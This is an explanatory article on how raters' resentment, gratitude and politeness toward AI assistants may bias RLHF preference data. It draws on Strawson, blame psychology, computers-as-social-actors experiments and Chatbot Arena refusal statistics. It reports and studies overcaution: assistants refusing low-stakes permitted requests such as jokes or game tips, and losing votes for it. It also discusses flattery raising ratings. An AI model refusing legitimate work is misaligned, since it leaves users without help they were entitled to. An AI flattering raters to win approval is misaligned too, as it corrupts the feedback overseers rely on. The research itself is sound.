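# How blame and praise toward AI assistants enter preference data

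## Preference labels, reward models and the psychology of praise and blame

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from human judgements. Developers show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and train the assistant to give answers like the preferred ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers who use it treat a preference for an answer as evidence that the answer is good. But people also react to whoever is answering them. They resent refusals, feel grateful for help and enjoy compliments. If they react to AI assistants in the same way, some of the preferences that developers interpret as judgements of the answers will instead be judgements of the assistant.

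Suppose a rater, meaning anyone whose judgement of an assistant's answer becomes feedback, compares two answers to a request for help opening a filing cabinet whose key is lost. One answer reads, in full, "I won't help with that." The other explains how to find the code number on the lock and order a replacement key. The rater picks the helpful answer. This may be because it was more useful, because the rater thought the refusal unwarranted, since people often lose the keys to their own furniture, or because the rater resented the refusal for seeming to treat an honest person as a thief.

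A preference label consists of a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which one the rater preferred, whatever the reason. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that public datasets often add a timestamp and sometimes an identifier for the rater, but usually nothing about the rater's condition at the time. The paper calls the label "a situated record of comparative judgment", as opposed to a measurement of quality. A few datasets do ask for reasons. The guidelines of NVIDIA's open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) require raters to justify each answer's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words and the ranking in another sentence or two. Even then, a rater who felt insulted may sincerely give "unhelpful" as the reason.

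### Where the labels come from

One of the best-documented collections is HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork to hold open-ended conversations with a language model. The workers wrote their own requests. At each turn they chose the more helpful and honest of two answers, and the conversation continued from there. The researchers mostly left the meaning of "helpful" to the workers' intuition, though longer instructions told them to ask whether an answer was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help. Early on, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data, so the temperaments of a few people could have strongly influenced it. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63%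 of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The interface also let workers mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues used this information only to discard the weakest preferences and gave every remaining comparison equal weight. A moderate preference therefore counted as much as a furious rejection. The meaning of a click also depended on the question the worker was answering. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so clicking the compliant answer marked it as the worse one.

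In other cases, raters judge responses to requests that somebody else wrote. OpenAI told its labellers to settle borderline cases by imagining themselves in the user's place and choosing the output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reprints part of these instructions.

The website Chatbot Arena collects preferences by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both with a button marked "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported over 240,000 votes, and a year later *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total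 above 3 million. The site, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, uses the votes to rank models publicly. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, but visitors can still vote against an anonymous model because its answer felt like a snub.

Users of ordinary products can also rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert describes this rating as a single bit of feedback, which developers can train on directly with methods designed for it. Strictly speaking, a thumbs-down is not a preference label, because the user sees only one answer and can compare it only with what they had hoped for.

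### From labels to a trained assistant

RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example requests with good answers. Next they train a second model, the reward model, on preference labels to give answers scores that predict human preference. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the assistant toward higher-scoring ones. A KL penalty limits this adjustment by growing as the assistant's output drifts from that of the model it started from.

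The link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability. If the helpful answer about the filing cabinet scores 1.5 and the refusal scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The formula predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose the helpful answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

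Reward models can be good at predicting which responses raters will prefer. When Bai and colleagues trained one on helpfulness data alone, its predicted probabilities matched the workers' choices very closely. But a reward model can predict that raters will reject a curt refusal without any information on why they reject it. According to Lambert, the single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

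### Resentment, gratitude and the two stances

Preference labels might reflect what Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, called reactive attitudes. These include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which are all reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show toward us. In his example, if someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes me resent them in that particular way. Similarly, I am much more grateful to someone who meant to benefit me than to someone whose plans happened to do me good.

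Strawson adds that the injury sometimes lies almost entirely in the attitude displayed, as with deliberate rudeness or studied indifference. A curt refusal can offend a rater in this way even if the request was only a test and the rater loses nothing by being refused. But a rater who merely wanted a better answer may feel only frustration or disappointment, which *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book on Strawson's lecture, places outside the reactive attitudes.

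Strawson contrasted this participant stance, in which we deal with someone as a party to a relationship, with an objective stance, in which we see them as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". The objective stance allows fear or pity but not resentment or gratitude. We take it toward small children and the severely deranged, and we can take it for a while toward ordinary adults, to escape the strain of involvement or out of curiosity. Strawson doubted that anyone could keep it up for long with normal people, whatever theory they held.

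Strawson was writing about humans, and whether any of this carries over to software is an empirical question, but his contrast fits the rater's situation rather well. The rater's job is to help train something, which calls for the objective stance. However, the set-up encourages personal reactions such as resentment, because the worker holds a conversation, judges whether the answer was a real attempt "to help me", or imagines dealing with a customer assistant. Someone rating another person's request can have these reactions too, since Strawson also describes indignation on somebody else's behalf, which is a vicarious form of resentment.

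Many people would deny that they hold a chatbot responsible for anything. In the survey behind *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 31% of participants attributed control to the humans behind the AI, and about 30% described chatbots as machines without consciousness. Such beliefs ought to favour the objective stance, but they may not determine how a person feels in the middle of a conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives several reasons why people blame computers anyway, including that the computer is often the nearest cause of the harm, that human-like design encourages people to see intentions in it, and that users expect too much of it.

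### Why "won't" should draw more blame than "can't"

Strawson observed that excuses such as "He couldn't help it" dissolve resentment without changing the injury. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) presents a psychological model of this observation with testable steps, called the Path Model. In this model, a person first notices that an event has broken a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it, and then whether the agent did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, the person considers the agent's reasons and assigns minimal blame for good ones and maximal blame for bad ones. If it was unintentional, the person asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity), and assigns little or no blame unless both are true.

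The evidence for this order comes partly from experiments in which participants read about a bad event and could ask for more information before assigning blame. They mostly asked about causes first, then about intention, then about reasons if the act was intentional. The pattern held even when they had only two seconds to accept or decline each piece of information. In another experiment, participants took longer to revise their blame when new facts showed that a seemingly unintentional act was intentional, or the reverse. But Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, argues that judgements of blame and of cause may influence each other. On a similar view, a rater already irritated by an answer might read more intention into it.

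Researchers have measured how many votes assistants lose by refusing, and a refusal can look either intentional or unintentional. In an ethical refusal, the assistant declines on moral, legal or safety grounds ("I won't"). This looks intentional, so blame should depend on whether the rater accepts the grounds, and a bare "I won't help with that" gives none. In a technical refusal, the assistant declines because it lacks the ability or the information ("I can't"), which should remove most of the blame. Both leave the user without help, so if raters respond only to usefulness, the two kinds of refusal should do about equally badly when everything else matches. If raters also blame the assistant, "won't" should do worse than "can't". This prediction applies only to refusals that the rater considers unjustified, and it fails when the rater doesn't believe the "can't".

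Malle and colleagues hold that blame needs warrant, so it isn't acceptable to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". Because people expect to have to justify their blame to others, they keep some track of the facts that would justify it. Malle and colleagues contrast this with anger, which needs no such grounds. A rater who presses a button usually doesn't have to explain the choice to anyone. If the theory is right, the social pressure that keeps ordinary blame tied to facts is weak in most feedback interfaces, though no experiment in *A Theory of Blame* involves rating an AI's answers.

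### The attitude effect

The attitude effect is the part of a preference label that comes from the rater's attitude toward the assistant and not from the merits of the answer. Write the score that a rater implicitly gives to an answer as merit plus attitude:

s(A) = m(A) + a(A)

Merit, m, covers everything the label is meant to measure. Attitude, a, is whatever resentment subtracts or gratitude adds on top. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives

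P(A preferred to B) = σ( [m(A) − m(B)] + [a(A) − a(B)] )

The earlier figure of 73% required a total difference of 1, which could be a merit gap of 1 with no attitude gap, or a merit gap of 0.5 plus an attitude gap of 0.5. In the second case, merit alone would have given 62%. Both cases produce the same labels, so collecting more labels of the same kind will not separate merit from attitude. The attitude gap can also reverse a result. If the refusal was the right answer and led by 0.4 on merit, only 40% of raters would choose the compliant response on merit alone, but an attitude gap of 0.8 against the refusal would raise that to 60%. Separating the two terms requires a comparison that changes one and holds the other constant. For example, when the label is meant to measure accuracy alone, raters could compare the refusal with the same refusal in kinder words.

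When a rater compares two answers, feelings that apply equally to both cancel out. A rater who dislikes all AI marks both answers down by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Arena data show a similar pattern with rising standards, which differ from resentment but also apply to both answers. Chen and colleagues examined 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that had not changed and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as voters' standards rose. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lack this protection because the rater sees only one answer, so a general dislike of AI doesn't cancel out.

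Raters' chance moods should average out too, provided they don't push labels in a particular direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that averaging over many labels removes this noise but leaves any bias that many raters share, however large the dataset. They propose a way to test this but report no measurements of raters. A reward model can learn a shared bias only if it also correlates with something visible in the text, such as a curt tone or the words "I won't". Training can then amplify even a small bias.

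Raters also make ordinary mistakes, which belong in neither term. Bai and colleagues observed that their workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A plausible link can fool a rater who feels no gratitude toward the assistant, so a label that doesn't match an answer's merit is not by itself evidence of an attitude effect.

### Legitimate dislike and bias

Preference labels should reflect much of the dislike users feel toward an assistant's answers. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how users react to different styles of chatbot feedback, one participant complained, "I did not need a lesson on spending," and said the chatbot had not done what they asked. Another felt shamed and thought the answer would have left them too upset to eat. These participants were reporting real defects in the answers, because an assistant is supposed to serve its users and a user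 may reasonably not want a lecture.

Even when both responses are refusals, a rater can prefer one for its content. The guidelines of *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a safety dataset, compare a bare "Sorry, I can't help you" with a refusal that also explains what to do if a dangerous chemical touches the skin, and rank the second higher because it contains more information. A rater who follows them has good reason to mark down the curt answer, even without feeling slighted by it.

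A rater's feeling, however strong, belongs in a label only if it tracks something the label is meant to measure, and that depends on the question the rater was asked. Irritation at a preachy tone is a valid reason for a rating if the question is which answer the rater would rather receive, but a bias if the question is which answer is more accurate. HH-RLHF's instructions say that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, so a worker who penalized rudeness was following them. The instructions also call "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" a good response to a question about air fares, and an invented price of $317 a terrible one. A worker who rewarded the invented fare out of annoyance at the admission would not have been judging what the workers were asked to label.

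The same instructions tell the assistant to decline highly inappropriate requests politely. A worker who resented the sneering tone of such a refusal would have been right to mark it down. But if the refusal was courteous and the worker marked it down because they resented the refusal itself, they would have recorded a grievance as a judgment about helpfulness.

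## What experiments show about thanking, flattering and blaming computers

In the early 1990s, when computers' replies were fixed scripts, psychologists began testing whether people treat computers the way they treat each other. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves led much of this work, known as Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). They held that people apply social rules to computers automatically. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a paper on why people respond so differently to chatbots, lists some of the findings: people answered a polite computer politely, applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured a computer on their own team. They did this even when they denied that computers call for social treatment. If that is right, a rater can believe that a chatbot is only software and still judge its answers partly as they would judge a person's.

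In the best of these experiments, researchers kept the computer's performance the same for everyone and changed only the person's relation to the machine. This let them separate people's attitudes toward the computer from how well it performed, which isn't possible with ordinary preference data.

### Politeness to the computer that asks

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people rate a computer more kindly when the computer itself asks for the rating, as diners do when the chef asks about a meal. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment from the original scripts and describes each step in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

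Each participant read 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer, then took a 12-question test. The computer marked the test and gave everyone 8 out of 12. The marking included praise for the computer's own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well", so that the polite response would be obvious. Participants then rated the tutoring and the marking on a list of adjectives including "helpful", "competent" and "fair". Some gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, and others used an identical one in the next room. In the original study, another group used pencil and paper. The researchers removed anything that might suggest a person, so the computer had no face, voice or name and never used the word "I".

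Heyselaar reports that in the original data, people who answered on the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, while those who answered next door gave 4.5. The teaching was identical, so its quality cannot explain the gap. The same-computer ratings also varied less from person to person. The researchers took this as a sign of white lies, because they expected honest opinions to differ more than polite ones. However, each group had only 10 people, all Stanford undergraduates.

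Even at face value, the result shows politeness, not gratitude. A participant could find the tutoring dull, feel nothing toward the machine and still avoid criticising it directly. Either way, a developer who collects ratings would get a score higher than the rater's real opinion.

### The failed replications

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1999 study, by Leichtmann and Nitsch in 2020, and records it as failed. They used robots, which ought to elicit more politeness than a desktop computer. 107 students at a German military university chatted for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot that asked about pets and favourite colours. Either Pepper itself, a second robot or a tablet computer then asked each student to rate Pepper and the conversation.

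On a five-point scale, Pepper's likability averaged 3.05 when Pepper did the asking, 2.78 when the other robot did and 3.09 when the tablet did. The differences were not statistically significant, and the scores were highest with the tablet, which should have drawn the most candid answers. Leichtmann and Nitsch had planned for a fairly large effect, and calculated that they would have needed 222 people to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. The students may also have enjoyed the conversation and so had no need to lie. Earlier variations with smartphones, websites and an animated character had given mixed results. In one, 108 people rated a smartphone about equally well whether they answered on that phone or on another one like it, but less well when they answered on their own phone.

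Heyselaar's replication is harder to dismiss because it kept the desktop computer and the original procedure. It had 132 participants, mostly Dutch students in their early twenties, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The white-lie pattern did not appear either. A study of this size had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, and the original effect was much larger.

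Both averages in the replication match that of the original same-computer group (5.6) rather than that of the group that used a second computer next door (4.5). Heyselaar offers a possible explanation. People today assume that computers are connected, so participants may have thought the first computer would have access to what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. Comparing averages across three decades and two countries is weak evidence, since the Dutch students may simply have liked the tutoring more. Still, a null result from this design can mean either that nobody was being polite or that everybody was.

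### Does the effect belong to new technology?

Nass and Reeves expected their findings to last. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and that a few decades of computing could not change such an old reflex. They expected the reflex in everyone, whatever their age or experience. Heyselaar's result counts against this. Heyselaar suggests instead that people respond socially only to technology that is still emerging. In the early 1990s, few homes had internet access and even daily users mostly typed documents and e-mail, so a computer that commented on their performance was a novelty. On this view, people might respond socially to chatbots for a while and then stop.

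The older literature fits this suggestion only loosely. Heyselaar counts a voice navigation system in 2005, a lost robot asking for help in 2016 and Amazon's Alexa as novel technologies that produced social responses, and a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 as familiar ones that did not. But a text chatbot may not have been familiar in 2003. Leichtmann and Nitsch's experiment also fits the theory poorly. Only 5 of their 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment before, so talking to Pepper was presumably new to nearly all of them, yet they showed no special courtesy to it.

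Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, offer another explanation, which is that people who have spent years with machines may have learned habits specific to machines and may now use those instead of the habits they use with people. They might be curt with a chatbot, test it, or expect it to obey instantly. This explanation and Heyselaar's both predict Heyselaar's null result. But if the social response fades as a device becomes familiar, as Heyselaar proposes, an experienced rater should be neutral, whereas a rater with machine-specific habits would have settled attitudes toward assistants that could still affect the labels.

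### Returning favours, slights and compliments

Like politeness, reciprocity matters for feedback. It is the social rule that people should help those who have helped them. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested it on 76 people with two tasks that looked unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed, and gave half the participants very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. In the second, participants could help a computer build a colour palette by comparing colours on the screen, and could stop whenever they liked. Half of them did this on the computer that had run the search, and half on an identical one. The important comparison among the four resulting groups is between people who had received equally good help but were now helping different computers.

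People who had received good help made an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them and 5.9 for a different one. When working for the computer that had helped them, they also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60), got more comparisons right (4.47 against 3.19) and reported a better mood. Among those who had received poor help, the ones who stayed with the same computer made more mistakes and felt worse than those who moved to a new one, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation.

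The higher count of correct comparisons could reflect more attempts, because 4.47 out of 11.0 is a lower success rate than 3.19 out of 5.9. The main result is also suspiciously strong. The paper reports a t value of 14.60, which with 38 people in the two groups implies a gap of nearly five standard deviations. A typical effect in social psychology is less than half a standard deviation. The degrees of freedom given for some of the other tests don't fit a design with four groups and 76 people, so part of the table may contain errors.

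Labelling preferences, like the task in Fogg and Nass's experiment, is work that people do to improve a machine. Raters who retaliate against an assistant might work carelessly, which only adds noise to the labels, or mark the assistant down, which biases them. The experiment gives some evidence of carelessness but none of marking down, because Fogg and Nass measured effort and accuracy and never asked anyone to rate the search results.

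An experiment on flattery measured something closer to a rating, namely what people thought of the computer. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their work, yet they reported a better mood than the neutral group, thought they had done better, and evaluated both the interaction and the computer more favourably. Their responses resembled those of people who believed the praise was sincere. The experiment was as small as the politeness study, with about 14 people per group. Researchers have since studied flattery by chatbots with far more data.

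### Tests with language-model chatbots

*The User-In-Context Framework* points out that participants in the classic experiments usually had a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots adapt to what their users write and may remember earlier conversations. These differences could make social responses stronger, but no published experiment appears to have run the same-or-other comparison with a language-model chatbot. Related tests mostly suggest that people respond socially to chatbots, but less than they do to other people.

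The best evidence for a social response comes from three experiments that Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues ran in 2026, with 100 people each, and reported in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. They instructed a language model to write like someone who was anxious or calm, extroverted or introverted, or whose personality matched or opposed the participant's own. People felt closer to the chatbot that shared their traits, even though they knew it was artificial. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, found that a conversational, human-sounding style made a chatbot feel more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

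In studies that compare AI with people directly, participants usually respond less favourably to AI. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that replies from a language model created more closeness than replies from humans, but only when the researchers labelled the model's replies as human. In a preregistered experiment with 3,552 people, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that participants in two-player economic games were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. Similarly, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to engage or appease an interviewer they believed to be human than one they believed to be a computer.

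People may also feel less gratitude toward an AI than toward a person. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) compared help from an AI with help from a human colleague and found that AI help felt more threatening to people's sense of themselves, even when they had asked for it. The paper's explanation is that reciprocity normally makes help easier to accept, but applies only unevenly to AI. If so, a user who gets an excellent answer may feel relieved to have it and slightly diminished by having needed it. These feelings could affect the user's rating in opposite directions.

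*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites a study by Lazebnik and colleagues in which politeness toward AI declined during an interaction, and declined faster than politeness between people. A paid annotator may judge answers for hours, so measurements from the first few minutes could overstate how polite the annotator is by the end of a shift.

### Who gets the blame for failure

People tend to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on something else, which can easily be a computer. Psychologists call this the self-serving bias. *Are Computers Scapegoats?* reports an experiment in which 80 people worked with a computer whose apparent personality was either similar or dissimilar to their own. After a bad outcome, people with a similar computer blamed it less and themselves more than people with a dissimilar one. People who had more control over the task also attributed the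 outcome more to themselves, whether it was good or bad. A user who wrote a vague prompt might likewise accept some of the blame for a vague answer, though the experiment involved nothing like a prompt.

A smaller experiment did not find the expected bias. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a navigation app presented as an intelligent teammate. They then told each student a randomly assigned rank, either first or 68th out of 74. The rank did not significantly affect how deliberately students thought the app had acted or how much they felt in control themselves. Less sociable students saw less intention in the app after losing than after winning, the reverse of scapegoating. With 31 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

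But the students' satisfaction did change. Supposed winners averaged 5.95 on a seven-point scale and supposed losers 4.31, even though they had been assigned to those groups at random. If the app had then asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the losers would probably have given more thumbs-down. They could have done so without resenting the app, because someone who believes they came 68th has a reason to think it gave slow directions, and most people are less satisfied after losing at anything. The experiment shows that an outcome can lower satisfaction even when the quality of the help stays the same, but it doesn't show that blame was the cause.

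Other researchers have measured blame directly, usually by asking people to read about an incident and assign responsibility. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. One would expect this from the Path Model of Malle and colleagues, because only something with a mind can act intentionally. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about incidents, such as an AI putting high-status staff ahead of others for vaccines, and divided the responsibility among those involved. On average, the AI received about 8%, the programmers 40% and the company 35%. People who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share.

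In the second study, Joo varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI with a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film, and others read about a plain program. The first group rated the AI's fault at 3.03 on a seven-point scale, and the second at 2.36. The third study, with 101 participants, had a similar result. When an AI showed violent videos to a small child, participants assigned it 10.2% of the responsibility if it was a guitar-playing AI called Tony and 5.8% if it was an unnamed algorithm. That difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Joo collected the data for these studies in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so few participants would have had much experience talking to an AI.

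In the second study, people held the humanised AI more responsible, but the two groups did not differ in how much they liked or trusted the AI. Joo infers that people who hold an AI responsible may not feel as negatively toward it as they would toward a human wrongdoer. This limits what we can infer about preference labels from studies of blame, because a rater could consider an assistant fully responsible for a bad answer and still give it the rating that the answer deserves.

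Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020), in *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, found that people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for a crash. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found that people divided responsibility between a driver and a warning system if the system used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, although they regarded both kinds of system as mere tools. These results show how readily people treat AI as something that can be at fault. As with the research above, neither study asked people to rate the quality of the AI's work.

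*To Err Is Human(-oid)* measured how customers evaluated service robots. Customers were more dissatisfied when a humanoid robot handled a service badly than when a robot without human features did, because they had expected more warmth from the humanoid one. Users might similarly judge a curt answer more harshly when it comes from an assistant whose persona has been friendly up to then. As with a preachy tone, whether this counts as bias depends on what the raters were asked to judge.

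### From the laboratory to the rating button

Users who click the thumb buttons under a chatbot's answer are in roughly the same position as the same-computer group in 1999, because they rate the assistant in its own window. If the politeness effect holds for chatbots, users will give kinder ratings there than in a separate survey. The flattery experiment also suggests this, since its participants evaluated the computer that had just complimented them. However, Heyselaar's result gives reason to expect little or no politeness from people who use these products every day. A separate survey may also not make users more candid if they assume that the same company reads it.

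A visitor comparing two anonymous answers on a site like Chatbot Arena has no history with either model and owes neither a favour. Politeness also has little effect on the comparison, because equal generosity to both answers cancels out. But Castiello and colleagues found that people warm to a chatbot for its writing style alone, and two anonymous answers can differ in style. An extroverted visitor may feel closer to the chattier one. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, although a visitor may legitimately prefer one style to another.

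The conversations in Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF data fall between these two cases. Workers chose between answers at each turn of a conversation, so they had time to develop goodwill or a grudge. A grudge would normally count equally against both answers, but it could change the choice if one of them repeated the original offence, for example by refusing again. Researchers could test this by showing people the same pair of answers after either a helpful or an unhelpful turn. If the earlier turn did not alter the merits of either answer, any shift in people's choices would be an effect of attitude.

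## Refusals and the votes against them

Any attitudes raters hold toward assistants may well show in how they judge refusals. The Path Model of Malle and colleagues implies that people will blame an assistant more for "I won't" than for "I can't", unless they accept its reasons. Visitors to Chatbot Arena have voted on thousands of refusals of both kinds.

### How refusals fared in Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, sorted the answers in 49,938 Arena comparisons by whether the model had declined the request and on what grounds. Pasch left out conversations with more than one prompt, in which a user might be rewording a request to get around an earlier refusal. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on most of them, and used it to label the full dataset. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for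 testing.

Besides ethical and technical refusals, the scheme includes disclaimers, in which the assistant states a reservation but attempts the task anyway. A disclaimer is ethical if, for example, the assistant says it doesn't encourage gambling and then supplies a betting formula, and technical if it says it can't be sure of Real Madrid's line-up but suggests a likely one.

| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
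|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Refusals tied more often than other answers, probably because both models often declined the same request. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won 8 comparisons for every 51 they lost, and technical refusals won 16 for every 46. Those odds differ by about 0.8 on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough to turn an even contest into one that the stronger answer wins 69% of the time. That would be a large effect if attitudes explained the whole difference.

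Pasch then used a regression to control for factors including which model wrote the answer, the type of answer it was compared with, the length of both answers and how close they were in meaning to the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. The raw gaps from normal answers were smaller (28 and 20 points), probably because refusals are often compared with other refusals, which raises their raw win rates.

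### Whether the gap measures blame

The 16-point difference between the two penalties is the nearest existing test of whether raters punish "won't" more than "can't", and it goes in the predicted direction. But the two kinds of refusal respond to different requests. In one of Pasch's examples of a technical refusal, the user asks for the current price of gold. If one model has no access to live prices, the other may not either, so its answer could well be outdated or invented, and a sensible voter might prefer the refusal. Ethical refusals often respond to requests that another model can fulfil, such as a request for a dark joke. A voter who feels no resentment would still choose the joke, because they asked for one.

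The classifier also sorted refusals by their reason, not by whether they used "won't" or "can't". Pasch's example of an ethical refusal tells someone asking how to hack a computer only that the assistant "cannot help with that request". Some voters may have taken such wording literally and thought the assistant was unable to help. If blame depends on seeing the refusal as a choice, these misreadings would shrink the measured gap, as would any refusals the classifier miscategorized.

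If the Path Model is right, voters should mind an ethical refusal less when the request was plainly bad. To check this, Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and requests for illegal advice. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts, and many of those were low-stakes requests, such as for jokes or ways to cheat in video games.

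Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of their comparisons and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%. Technical refusals came fairly close to the flagged group, winning 16% and losing 46%. Much of the gap between "won't" and "can't" therefore comes from refusals that may have been unwarranted. This fits the Path Model, but it would also happen if voters judged only merit, because an unwarranted refusal is a worse answer than a warranted one.

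The moderation tool is only a rough guide to whether a refusal was warranted, because it detects types of content, and a violent scene in a story may be acceptable. Refusals of prompts flagged for violence won only 5% of the time, against 15% for prompts flagged as illicit. The 5% figure may be wrong, since the results for violent prompts (234 refusals) and sexual prompts (42 refusals) are identical in every column, possibly because of a copying error.

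The disclaimers are evidence against the idea that voters simply resent moralising. A response with an ethical disclaimer expresses disapproval but still helps. In the regression, ethical disclaimers carried a 7-point penalty and technical disclaimers a 10-point penalty, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true penalties may be equal. Voters may have forgiven the disapproval because they got what they wanted. In that case they would resent a moral objection only when it also kept them from getting an answer. But the result would be the same if voters cared only about getting help.

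Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher. For technical refusals, the increase was about 3 points and not statistically significant. The difference between these increases is within the margin of error, so the results don't establish that voters care more about reasons in ethical refusals than in technical ones. Longer refusals may also contain useful background or alternatives, which would make them better responses. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt also did slightly better, by 1.6 points for ethical refusals and 2.5 for technical ones.

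### AI judges and the same answers

One way to deal with the difference in prompts is to have other judges compare the same pairs. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, choose the better answer in each pair or declare a tie. The study's regressions did not control for which model wrote the answer, so its human penalties differ slightly from those above.

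| Judge | Penalty for ethical refusals | Penalty for technical refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 32 points | 20 points |
| GPT-4o | 12 points | 20 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 23 points | 29 points |

GPT-4o penalised technical refusals about as much as voters did. But both AI judges penalised ethical refusals less than technical ones, whereas voters penalised them more. The AI judges declared far fewer ties, which raises win rates for every type of answer, but the ratios of wins to losses show the same reversal.

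Better competing answers alone can't explain why ethical refusals did worse with voters, because the AI judges read the same answers and did not apply the same extra penalty. The voters and the AI judges must have valued ethical refusals differently. Pasch suspects this is because developers train the AI judges to refuse certain requests, so the judges may treat a refusal as a sign of good behaviour. Pasch calls this a moderation bias, but takes no position on whether the voters or the AI judges are right.

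The voters had also written the requests and presumably wanted the results, such as a dark joke, whereas GPT-4o was judging responses to requests it hadn't written. That difference could explain why the voters were harsher, even if they felt no resentment. Human raters with no stake in the requests would be a better comparison. If they were as lenient as GPT-4o, the voters were probably harsher because they had been refused something they wanted, but they could have been either disappointed or resentful.

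### Finding preferences without choosing them in advance

Pasch set out to study refusals. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead developed a method for finding what raters reward or punish without deciding beforehand what to look for. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems.

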